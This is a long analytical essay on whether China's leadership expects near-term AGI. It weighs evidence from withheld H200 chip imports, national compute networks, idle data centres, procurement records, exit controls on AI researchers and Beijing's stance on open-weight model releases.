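In February 2026, Kyle Chan published a similar list of three indicators of a race in *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan 2026): whether Beijing rushed to import chips from Nvidia (the American company that dominates the market), centralised compute, or pushed Chinese companies from open models to closed ones. He found no sign of a race in any of them, and wrote that a sudden shift would deserve notice. Because he named the indicators in advance, events since then are a fair test of the first two.

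### The chips in Hong Kong

Beijing had already turned down the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Washington blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Within weeks, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws and officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. But the H20 has less than a fifth of the H200's raw speed, so even leaders in a hurry to develop AI might have turned it down.

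The H200 is a much better test. It isn't Nvidia's newest chip, but no Chinese chip matches it for training, and the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy it. By May 2026 the United States had licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), although the records list them as approved and not shipped. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August. By early November about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to two unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report.

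The H200 chips that Beijing was holding back in storage in Hong Kong would add more than a quarter to China's AI computing capacity. Nvidia rates the H200 at roughly one PFLOPS (a thousand trillion calculations a second) at 16-bit precision, the usual basis for China's official totals. The stored chips would therefore supply about 600 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS), compared with China's total of 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026.

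Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October one seller was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over three million of a less powerful Nvidia card, at a total list price above $35 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). These orders are evidence of what the three companies expect to need, but they are weak evidence of what Xi expects.

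The refusal hurt the companies less than the stockpile suggests, because they can use chips abroad. Each may have an American licence for up to 100,000 H200s, most of which must stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). ByteDance alone has invested more than $2.1 billion in data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor. But leaders who thought AGI would decide the balance of power would surely not want to depend on data centres in Malaysia, which American pressure could shut down.

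### Low urgency or self-reliance?

Chinese leaders could refuse the H200 because they see no hurry, or because they expect AGI and want to reach it on chips that Washington can't cut off. A RAND report on Chinese industrial policy, summarised in Chan (2025), *China's AI industrial policy*, gives some support to the second motive. It finds that China is building alternatives to every layer of AI technology largely to withstand American sanctions.

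Wanting to be self-reliant would explain building Chinese chips, but it isn't enough to explain refusing American ones. A chip already in a Chinese data centre keeps working after an embargo, so leaders who feared a cut-off next year would have good reason to stockpile this year. Chinese chipmakers would also lose few sales to imports in the short run, because they could sell everything they made and still leave nearly 40% of demand for their chips unmet. China's largest chip foundry can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, while demand for Chinese chips exceeds 4.2 million, according to *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

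Imports would damage the long-term effort to get engineers to write software for Chinese chips, since most engineers will keep using Nvidia's if they can. Beijing is giving up compute now for independence later. That is sensible if its leaders think the important years are in the 2030s, but strange if they think those years are 2027 to 2030.

Fear of sabotage is a better objection, though there is evidence against it. Chinese officials who believed that Nvidia's chips contained a hidden off switch might refuse them however soon they expected AGI. But in July 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, and should prefer Chinese chips for running finished models. Officials would be unlikely to let the country's best laboratories use chips they thought were sabotaged.

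An example with invented numbers shows how far the refusal should move an estimate. Suppose we start with a 20% probability that China's leaders hold the near-term view, and that leaders who held it would refuse large-scale imports 15% of the time, while other leaders would refuse half the time. The refusal then lowers the probability to about 7%. If near-term believers would refuse 30% of the time, because they feared sabotage or wanted to bargain with Washington, the probability falls only to 13%.

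We can't tell from the refusal whether leaders expect AGI in 2038 or never think about it. The exception for training is slightly more informative. A hedging government would reserve the scarcest chips for the laboratories most likely to build AGI, but a government that only wanted good chatbots might do the same.

### A power grid for compute

Chan's second indicator has moved a little since February. In April 2026 China's leaders made computing power one of six national infrastructure networks, along with water, electricity, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. Grouping it with these networks fits fairly well with the reading that they see AI as an ordinary technology.

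The network is mainly a marketplace. More than 10,000 businesses use it to rent computing from over 200 suppliers, and it is linking platforms in all 31 provincial-level regions (Xinhua, *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure*, 2026). In June a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said market forces would play the decisive role (China Daily, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*, 2026). Renting out spare capacity in distant provinces helps hospitals and car makers much more than it helps a laboratory training one enormous model, because the chips training that model must be close together to exchange data constantly.

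*China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (Xiong, 2026) reports that by October the country's computing network could monitor and coordinate computing power nationwide. A government that knows where the chips are could requisition them more quickly, so outsiders would have less warning than in February.

Unnamed sources told Bloomberg in June that officials were also drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a connected network of AI data centres. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Chinese suppliers would provide 80% of the technology. The state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom would be among the builders. If Beijing adopts the plan, the state will control far more compute than it does now. But it would do so by adding its own data centres, not by taking over those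 of Alibaba and Tencent, which is the step Chan said to watch for.

The nearest thing to a concentration of compute is in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. Its data centres had about 1.2 gigawatts of capacity online in 2025, and by June 2026 its working and planned sites together totalled 12.5 gigawatts. ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others went there for cheap electricity, local government support and a short distance to Beijing. A state crash programme might well choose Ulanqab for the same reasons, so satellite pictures of the city would do little to distinguish such a programme from commercial building.

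### Idle data centres

China had more than 500 AI computing centres in operation by June 2026, and many were mostly idle. A state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, calculated that users consumed 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025, or about 37%. A research institute belonging to the server maker Inspur put average use at about 30%.

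A higher figure, that 80% of China's data centres may be idle, spread from a JPMorgan report. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (Guancha, 2026) objects that this figure lumps ordinary data centres together with those built for AI. It also distinguishes five meanings of utilisation: whether the racks contain machines, whether the machines are on, how heavily the chips are used, how much of that use advances the training of a model, and whether anyone is paying. Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud, quoted in Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), calculated utilisation of 30% by multiplying two averages, 0.6 of the chips' rated efficiency and 0.5 of a full load. A busy centre with poor software would look partly idle on this measure.

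Meanwhile, good chips are scarce. Alibaba's chief executive told investors that almost no cards in its cloud servers were idle. A Shanghai telecoms executive said in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time."

The empty halls don't support the near-term reading, because the waste it predicts is the kind that saves time. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, saved time by paying for several ways of making bomb material at once, since nobody knew which would work first. A half-empty computing centre in a county with no AI companies has no such benefit, and China is short of advanced chips, which Beijing was keeping in Hong Kong.

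Local ambition explains the empty halls better. Higher authorities judge local officials by investment and the number of racks installed, while companies care about what an hour of computing costs. In 2024 China had 458 tenders related to AI computing centres, and one county in Shandong alone planned to spend 1.5 billion yuan. The cities were not especially focused on AI. In a count of their new five-year plans, 257 cities mentioned drones and light aviation and only 119 mentioned AI. The planning agency has since tightened the rules on where companies can build large centres, as we would expect if the government saw them as bad investments.

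### Chinese and American spending

China is spending far less than the United States, and the gap is widest among companies. By February 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had announced about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it for AI. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, and it later signalled that it would spend more. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026. If Alibaba spends a third of its original promise each year, the two Chinese companies' spending comes to about $41 billion a year, or 6% of the American figure.

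The gap in data centre capacity is narrower. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) uses records of individual sites to estimate that China had more than 24 gigawatts of data centres, against 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. It also rejects the common assumption that Chinese data centres are empty. The estimate includes data centres that do ordinary computing, and Chinese data centres probably do less AI computing per watt because their chips are older or less efficient.

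Comparing Chinese and American companies' spending is poor evidence of what Beijing believes, because export controls held down Chinese spending for years and American companies can raise money more easily. State spending is somewhat better evidence. In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), which is small for this industry. The draft data-centre plan is much larger, at about 400 billion yuan a year.

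That is close to 0.3% of China's economic output. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of America's in its peak year, so the plan would be large enough for a crash programme. But heavy spending alone doesn't show that Xi expects AI to overturn the balance of power, since China also invested about 850 billion yuan in railways in 2024. What the state buys, and how quickly, is more informative than the total. Buying mostly Chinese chips over five years and spreading them across a national network looks more like railway investment than a crash programme.

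### Reading procurement notices

Government bodies in China publish many of their tenders, which let analysts see individual purchases. Analysts collect notices from procurement websites, search them for terms such as "neural network" or "unmanned", read the results to remove false matches, and record the buyer, supplier, price and purpose of each purchase.

A single procurement notice seldom proves much. On 21 October 2026 a procurement result from Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under American export restrictions, named a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) points out that the result did not confirm that the cards had arrived or identify where they came from. The result is reasonable evidence that the university wanted H200s and thought it could get them.

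Larger samples of contracts are more useful. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a CSET report by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020, drawn from more than 66,000 procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state-owned defence companies. The largest group was for autonomous vehicles, followed by systems for intelligence and surveillance. Others covered maintenance, electronic warfare, training and target recognition. The report estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

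In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, also of CSET, studied 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, mainly to find out who the suppliers were. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies outside the traditional state defence industry.

The PLA's purchases appear to be for narrow uses of AI as a tool, such as better drone navigation and software that predicts when an engine will fail. They are little evidence of whether Xi expects AGI, because the PLA would buy these things either way and an AGI programme would probably not appear in public procurement notices. The PLA keeps its most sensitive contracts secret, its own laboratories can do research without a tender, and companies pay for their own largest training runs. Suppose a public notice for AGI research had a 5% chance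 of appearing under the near-term reading and a 1% chance otherwise. Finding none would lower the probability of the near-term reading from 20% to about 19%.

Both studies are also too old to show whether the Chinese government changed its mind in 2025 or 2026. The first covers a year before ChatGPT, and the second stops a month before DeepSeek's success.

### Institutes with AGI in their names

China funds research that is openly about AGI. Chan lists state-run institutes in Beijing, Chongqing and Hefei. The best known is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which Song-Chun Zhu founded after leaving the University of California, Los Angeles. Zhu doubts that language models will lead to AGI, because they learn narrow skills from huge amounts of text. He wants a machine that learns from little data and sets its own tasks, as a child does. His researchers have built a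 virtual child called Tong Tong to test the idea.

Zhu also heads a Peking University institute in Wuhan, where researchers are working on a large simulation of social life that officials could use in governing. Hannas, Chang and Chou of CSET argue in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that the city offers China another route to AGI. Wuhan is putting AI into factories, shops and public administration, and the systems could become more capable by learning from what happens there.

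This is a problem for any analyst who infers beliefs from chip purchases. A leadership that expected AGI to come from Zhu's methods would not need 600,000 H200s, so refusing them would show only that it doubted the American route. A small budget would also be weak evidence against a belief in Zhu's methods, since they are supposed to need little data.

Still, different cities and universities sponsor their own institutes, and the biggest state plans are for ordinary data centres. Leaders who thought Zhu would succeed within five years ought to be moving the country's best researchers and a great deal of money to him. Supporting several routes without committing heavily to any best fits the view that leaders are hedging.

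### When does a crash programme pay?

Even a leadership that firmly expected AGI might see no point in a crash programme. Levin and Maas, in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), argue that such a programme becomes worthwhile only once researchers understand the problem well enough to have a clear plan for solving it. Before then, extra money funds research without a clear direction. Afterwards, a state could greatly shorten the remaining work by spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

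In the earlier model, whether a government should fund a crash programme depends on how much the programme would raise its chance of success, not only on how likely AGI is. Suppose a leadership thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI arriving within five years and a 30% chance of its own companies having it by then, and values having it at 100. With no clear plan, a crash programme might raise that 30% to 32%, which makes it worth 2 and not worth funding if it costs 10. With a clear plan, it might raise the chance to 50%, which makes it worth 20. Both leaderships have the same AGI forecast, but only the one with a clear plan would start buying up chips.

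Many American researchers would say there is already a plan for reaching AGI, which is to give the present kind of model more compute. If Xi believed that, the Hong Kong chips would be hard to explain. Chan thinks people in China are less sure that today's methods are enough to reach AGI. Chinese leaders might also be content to be fast followers. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in early 2026 that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once someone has shown that it works.

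Levin and Maas also warn that governments could change course rather suddenly once they thought the threshold had been crossed. Beijing's restraint in November 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what it would do after a convincing American breakthrough. New chip factories take years to build, but customs officials could begin releasing the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong within days, so that stockpile is a good place to look for the first sign of a change.

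## What do China's controls on researchers, companies and models show?

In April 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, wrote to Stalin urging him to build an atomic bomb. Flerov had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves, and he had gone to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found that American journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission and that the leading researchers in the field no longer published on it. He concluded that the researchers were secretly working on a bomb.

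He was right, but his inference depended on several facts. Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939, so the later absence of papers was a change. The subject was still full of open questions, so they had not simply finished with it. The journals went on printing other physics, so wartime disruption could not explain the gap. The best rival explanation was radar research, which had drawn many physicists away from their usual work, but that would have reduced the number of papers in most branches of physics instead of eliminating them in one.

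Even so, the silence was better evidence of what physicists believed than of what President Roosevelt had decided. Leo Szilard, Gregory Breit and other scientists persuaded colleagues and editors to hold back fission papers in 1940, more than a year before Roosevelt approved an all-out effort, so an analyst who inferred a presidential decision from the missing papers that winter would have been wrong.

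Chinese AI researchers choose where to work based on their own hopes about pay, family and science. The rules on whether they may leave China reflect an official's judgement, though not necessarily Xi's.

### Where researchers choose to work

Most studies of AI talent start from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and trace where researchers with accepted papers studied and now work. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, does this for the 2025 conference. In 2022, 27.1% of top researchers worked in China and 46.4% in the United States. By 2025, China's share had risen to 40.6% and the American share had fallen to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

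凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of a sample of 10,280 top researchers took their first degree in China. Of these, 69% were working in China, up from 57% in 2022. They make up about 41% of the whole sample (60% × 69%), which is almost exactly the share of all the researchers who work in China. So nearly all the top researchers working in China took their first degree there, though some later studied or worked abroad. Beijing has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants, but it has attracted few foreigners.

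An October 2026 New York Times article, reprinted as The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite journey. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes that person as a researcher who moved from the United States to China, which could be read as counting Chinese researchers who returned home. The New York Times article was about recruiting foreigners, so the ratio more probably compares Chinese researchers in America with Americans in China.

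Studies seem to disagree about how many Chinese researchers return home. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) tracked a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (The Star, 2025) reports that of 100 top Chinese researchers working in the United States in 2019, 87 were still there. But Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, in a study for the Hoover Institution and Stanford University (2026), found that 70.3% of the internationally mobile researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had ended up in China. Most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States had also returned.

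The two studies started from different groups. Carnegie began with people in America and looked at who had left. Johnston and Zegart began with the 356 researchers who wrote seven papers from a Chinese company, so they would naturally find many who had returned to China and few who had stayed abroad. Their finding therefore does not mean that most Chinese researchers in America go home.

They also found that 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. This is good evidence that China can build strong models with researchers it trained itself, but very weak evidence of when Xi expects AGI, because good universities would produce them whatever he expected.

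These figures also change slowly, because many of the researchers in the 2025 sample decided where to study years earlier, before the latest American visa restrictions. From 2026, staying in China is not a free choice for researchers who need permission to leave. If the 69% rises again, analysts will have trouble telling how much of the increase came from better jobs and how much from exit restrictions.

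### The controls of 2025 and 2026

China has long limited foreign travel by nuclear scientists, university researchers and the staff of state-owned companies. It began to treat private AI companies similarly in early 2025. Officials reportedly advised leading AI researchers and founders to avoid the United States, and news reports said DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports.

In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up founded in China that had moved to Singapore, for about $2 billion. In March 2026 China reportedly barred Manus's chief executive from leaving the country, according to CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a notice from a Japanese trade-control centre. In April China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase. *China is keeping its best AI talent to itself via travel restrictions* cites a Bloomberg report from the same month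 that Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance would need official approval before accepting American capital.

By late May some senior AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Employers were asking some of them to hand over their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. In June and early July officials discussed limiting foreign access to China's best models. On 31 July the government announced new exit rules, which took effect on 15 September (Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026)).

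In late September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives would now also need approval to travel. *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) describes the change as an extension of controls that China had used on scientists and state companies. Newspapers in several countries carried the story, but nearly all relied on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, so an analyst should count the coverage as one report.

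At least four motives could explain these measures, and each predicts something different.

| Motive | Whom or what the controls should cover | What should happen to the controls later |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation of AGI | The people and methods behind the most capable models | Laboratories stop publishing and leading researchers drop out of sight |
| Protecting industrial secrets | Valuable engineers in chips, robots and AI alike | Engineers stay in China, but companies keep selling or publishing finished products |
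| Retaliation | American companies, investors and users | Beijing eases them in return for American concessions |
| Fear of cyberattack | Models that are good at hacking | Limits apply to users inside China too |

### Who may not travel

The travel controls look most like an effort to protect industrial secrets, mainly because they cover chip executives as well as AI researchers. Chip executives' knowledge is worth protecting whether or not AGI is coming. An executive at a well-known Chinese AI chip company told 星島日報 (*中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批*, 2026) that he and other staff who handled secrets had been under travel restrictions for several years, and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. His spouse and children could still travel, and the children could apply to study abroad. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that China is gradually extending an old secrecy system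 to a new industry.

The rule on families makes more sense if officials fear that engineers will emigrate than if they fear that engineers will reveal methods at foreign conferences. Controlling the engineer is enough to prevent a leak, while controlling the spouse and children also discourages emigration, since few people would leave for good without their families. Permanently losing a top researcher would be a disaster for leaders who expected AGI in 2029, but it would also hurt leaders who only wanted a strong software industry.

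Sources told Bloomberg that officials would add more names to the list, and those additions could be more informative. They would give some support to the near-term reading if most of the people added came from the small teams that train the largest models and from institutes that openly pursue AGI, but not if officials added battery and robot engineers at the same rate.

The other two motives explain the travel controls poorly. China began restricting AI staff before Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, so fear of Mythos can't have started the policy, although it may have hastened the later steps. Keeping Chinese researchers at home would also be an odd way to punish Washington, which has made it harder for American companies to hire foreign researchers.

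The new exit rules are weaker evidence than the controls on named researchers because they are so broad, also covering warnings to tourists and the registration of visa agents. The most important part for AI is Article 4. As translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), it lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger "industrial security or technological security". The article sets no time limit on such a ban, but limits bans for crimes committed abroad to three years.

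The lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026) point out in *841 号令深度解读* that the rules do not create a general requirement for permission to leave the country. Officials who require AI staff to ask before every trip must therefore be relying on other powers or on unpublished instructions. Asia Times (2026) interprets the rules as a way to stop experienced engineers from leaking know-how in industries under export control, and this interpretation fits the wording well.

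How officials use the rules will matter more than the wording. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders would learn how far the power extends only once there were cases. Even then they may not learn, because under Article 6 officials need not tell people about a ban if doing so could affect national security. Some researchers may not discover that they are on a list until they reach the airport, so a low number of known bans would be poor evidence that there are few.

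### Manus and American money

Manus was a strange company to protect if Beijing's main concern was AGI. Its product was an agent that ran largely on other companies' models, so its sale would not have deprived China of a laboratory capable of training a frontier model. Officials had more reason to worry that if Manus could move to Singapore and sell itself to Meta, other Chinese founders could do the same, taking engineers and customers with them. China also investigated whether other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export-control laws, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by The Straits Times.

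Retaliation may have played some part, since the decision hurt a large American company while Washington was limiting China's access to chips. If retaliation was the main motive, Beijing should be willing to reverse the decision in exchange for concessions. It had a chance to do so in the formal AI talks that Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng began in September 2026. An offer to let Meta keep Manus in return for looser chip rules would have been good evidence that officials didn't regard Manus's technology as vital.

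The approval rule for American capital is harder to interpret. The United States had restricted American investment in Chinese AI since January 2025, so Beijing could have been retaliating. It could also have feared that investors would learn too much about how the laboratories work. Its treatment of other foreign investors would help to separate these motives. Beijing would still welcome money from Europe or the Gulf if it was retaliating, but would probably examine that money just as closely if it was guarding secrets.

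China also tightened its rules on Chinese investment abroad from 1 July 2026. Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026) describes a system for supervising overseas investment in general. Like the exit rules, that system is too broad to reveal much about the government's views on AGI.

### Which models may leave?

The talks on limiting foreign access to Chinese models come closest to what leaders who expected AGI would want. China's commerce ministry led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai attended. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that officials had discussed limiting access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The limits could apply to both closed models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. One source said officials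 had also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence.

Reuters did not learn whether or when any limits would take effect. The closest thing to a design came from Chinese legal experts at a discussion in May, which a journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised. Under their proposal, developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, officials would review more advanced ones, and companies would either withhold the most sensitive models from the public or offer them only inside China.

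If officials feared that criminals would use a model to attack Chinese banks and power stations, they would have to restrict it inside China as well as abroad. If they mainly wanted to keep its abilities from Americans, they could let Chinese companies use it freely. Testing models for hacking ability before release would also suggest that officials feared cyberattacks. Controls on training methods and research papers, even for models with little hacking ability, would be better evidence that officials expected something like AGI.

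Two of Reuters' sources said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. This fear may explain the meetings, but it does not explain the limits discussed there very well, because keeping foreigners away from Chinese models would not stop an American model from breaking into Chinese computers. Better defences would help more, and so might a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, has called for such a model, though 360 sells heavily to the government and would probably benefit.

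China could also plausibly be imitating Washington. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The government later lifted the controls on Fable. Chinese officials who had just watched this could easily have concluded that a great power should have such controls, without forming a view on AGI.

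Xi then supported open-source AI in his Shanghai speech on 17 July. Some observers took this as a decision to keep publishing models, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. He notes that Xi's phrase "open source and openness" goes back to the 2017 national AI plan, before large language models existed, and that Xi's next point was about security and control. Webster's view seems right, since officials were discussing limits in the same month that Xi praised openness.

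The model releases Beijing has allowed are more informative than the speech. Webster argues that the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, so its officials must not have seen an unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3. In early December 2026, the strongest open-weight models in the world were Chinese, and there was still no sign of a general ban on releasing weights.

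Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to release open models. Such models attract investors, engineers and foreign users, and a company short of chips can let customers run them on their own machines. Webster doubts that political dissent would lead China to ban open models, because the state already watches its internet so closely. He thinks a growing cyber threat to China could lead to a ban, but American and British government testers found in July that top Chinese models still lagged in offensive cyber abilities.

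### Models go out, people stay in

The near-term view does not explain the overall pattern of controls well. Beijing lets anyone in the world download some of China's best models, but some of the people who built them need permission to travel abroad, even on holiday. Leaders who held the near-term view should want to keep both the models and the people at home.

The pattern makes sense if officials mainly want to protect China's ability to keep making models. A published model shows what a laboratory achieved, but leaves out much of what its engineers learned from failed experiments. A researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore called this knowledge "the tacit layer" in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). China keeps its engineers and their know-how when a company publishes weights, but loses both when the engineers emigrate.

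In the earlier example with invented numbers, exit controls raised the probability of the near-term reading from 20% to 25%. Suppose leaders who held that view and had already restricted travel would still allow open releases 30% of the time, while other leaders would allow them 70% of the time. The continued releases then lower the probability from 25% to about 13%. But American laboratories are ahead and might learn little from Chinese models, so leaders who held the near-term view might have less reason to block releases. If they would allow them half the time, the probability falls only to about 19%.

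Beijing's willingness to allow the release of today's models is also weak evidence of what it would do with a much stronger one. *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, considered three outcomes for the first Chinese model as capable as Mythos: an ordinary open release, early access for ministries and trusted companies followed by a wider release, and indefinite secrecy. Among its writers, Jordan put the chance of secrecy at 15% and Irene put it at 45%. A gap that wide between people who follow the same news suggests that the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

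Irene's argument for secrecy was that China had hidden strategic projects before, including its early work on nuclear weapons and satellites, and that a model is easier to hide than a factory. But she thought a secret project would be hard to staff, because China has few star AI researchers and they know one another. Analysts can therefore use a version of Flerov's test. If Beijing moved its best researchers into a secret programme, their names would probably start to disappear from papers and conferences.

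Some of DeepSeek's leading researchers were still publishing openly in April 2026. Johnston and Zegart identified 31 researchers who appeared on all seven of the company's main papers, including that month's paper on V4. These researchers are among the people a secret programme would most want, so their continued publishing is modest evidence against a large programme that had already absorbed DeepSeek's best staff. However, a smaller programme could have recruited elsewhere, and researchers can publish some of their work while hiding the rest.

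If the names do disappear, analysts will find it harder to interpret than Flerov did, because AI companies have an obvious commercial reason to stop publishing that American fission physicists lacked. In 2023, OpenAI published very little about how it built GPT-4, though no government had ordered it to keep quiet. Some Chinese companies have also begun to keep their models closed to make money. Researchers who can't travel will also disappear from foreign conferences, even if they are still doing ordinary work at Alibaba.

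An analyst would therefore need to look at who stopped publishing and when. Companies that stopped for commercial reasons would probably do so at different times, and would go on selling access to their models abroad. University researchers, who have no product to protect, would keep publishing. If several rival companies and the main university groups all stopped within a few months, and their best-known scientists stopped appearing even at conferences inside China, a government order would be by far the most likely explanation.

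## Which overall reading of Beijing fits the evidence best?

Specialists on China have read the same plans, budgets and travel rules and reached opposite conclusions. Some think China's leaders have made AGI a national goal, while others think those leaders are barely interested in it.

### The case that AGI is a state goal

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, whose team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI, think outsiders make too much of the ambiguity in the Chinese term 通用人工智能. They told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that "both sides are talking the same endgame," and that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. Chinese writers often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term.

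This camp accepts that China is ahead of America in putting AI to use. But a CSET commentary argues that China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI" and is funding several routes to it. These include large language models, systems modelled on the brain, links between brains and computers, and embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world, usually through a robot. If embodied AI is the right route, using AI in factories can help develop AGI as well as make money, so China's enthusiasm for doing so is not evidence against an interest in AGI.

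Johnson likewise describes research and adoption as "inseparable pillars" in his October 2025 analysis for the Jamestown Foundation. Adoption brings growth and political legitimacy, and research gives the party control of the technology. The state builds computing centres, runs competitions and sets standards, and companies turn the results into products. He lists AGI competitions in Inner Mongolia (more than 120 companies) and Anhui (more than 300 teams), and an AGI software centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

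Johnson's argument explains why leaders who wanted AGI might still talk mostly about hospitals and factories, but almost any AI policy would fit the argument. It also concerns what China wants rather than when its leaders expect to get it, so most of Johnson's evidence fits the hedging reading at least as well as the near-term one.

### The case that Beijing is not racing

Chan thinks Chinese leaders have little reason to race, given doubts in China about today's methods and confidence there that the country could catch up. He compares the AI+ plan to "Internet+", a 2015 programme to spread the internet through the economy. He writes that nobody "won" the internet and that the question was who could make the most of it.

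Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke made a similar case in The Wire China in September 2025. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current AI as a promising step towards AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. They think China's leaders mainly want AI to help the economy move beyond cheap exports. They also pointed to a 2025 law that promised private companies stronger rights, which would be an odd priority for a government about to force those companies into a crash programme.

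The early funding suggests that AGI was not a top priority for Beijing. After the Politburo endorsed 通用人工智能 (AGI) in 2023, the industry ministry included it in a funding round, but the projects aimed at data centres with just 1,024 graphics chips, according to a debate published by ChinaTalk. The same round also covered humanoid robots and the metaverse.

A 2023 *People's Daily* article that this camp likes to cite doesn't settle what the Politburo meant. Chan and ChinaTalk both use it to show that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI. But in Chan's own translation, the writer says general AI is "also known as strong AI", an old name for machines that think as people do, and can generalise in a human-like way. The writer's examples, though, such as combining text, images and speech, were modest even for 2023.

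Xi may still have very high hopes for AI as a tool. In *China's AI Strategy*, the editor who introduces Di describes Xi's belief that AI can fix all of China's problems as "no less messianic" than the American pursuit of superintelligence.

Qian is between the two camps. She calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning its leaders are interested in AGI but not convinced it is coming soon. She notes that AGI is missing from the Five-Year Plan's executive summary, and suspects that officials support embodied AI with a shrinking workforce in mind.

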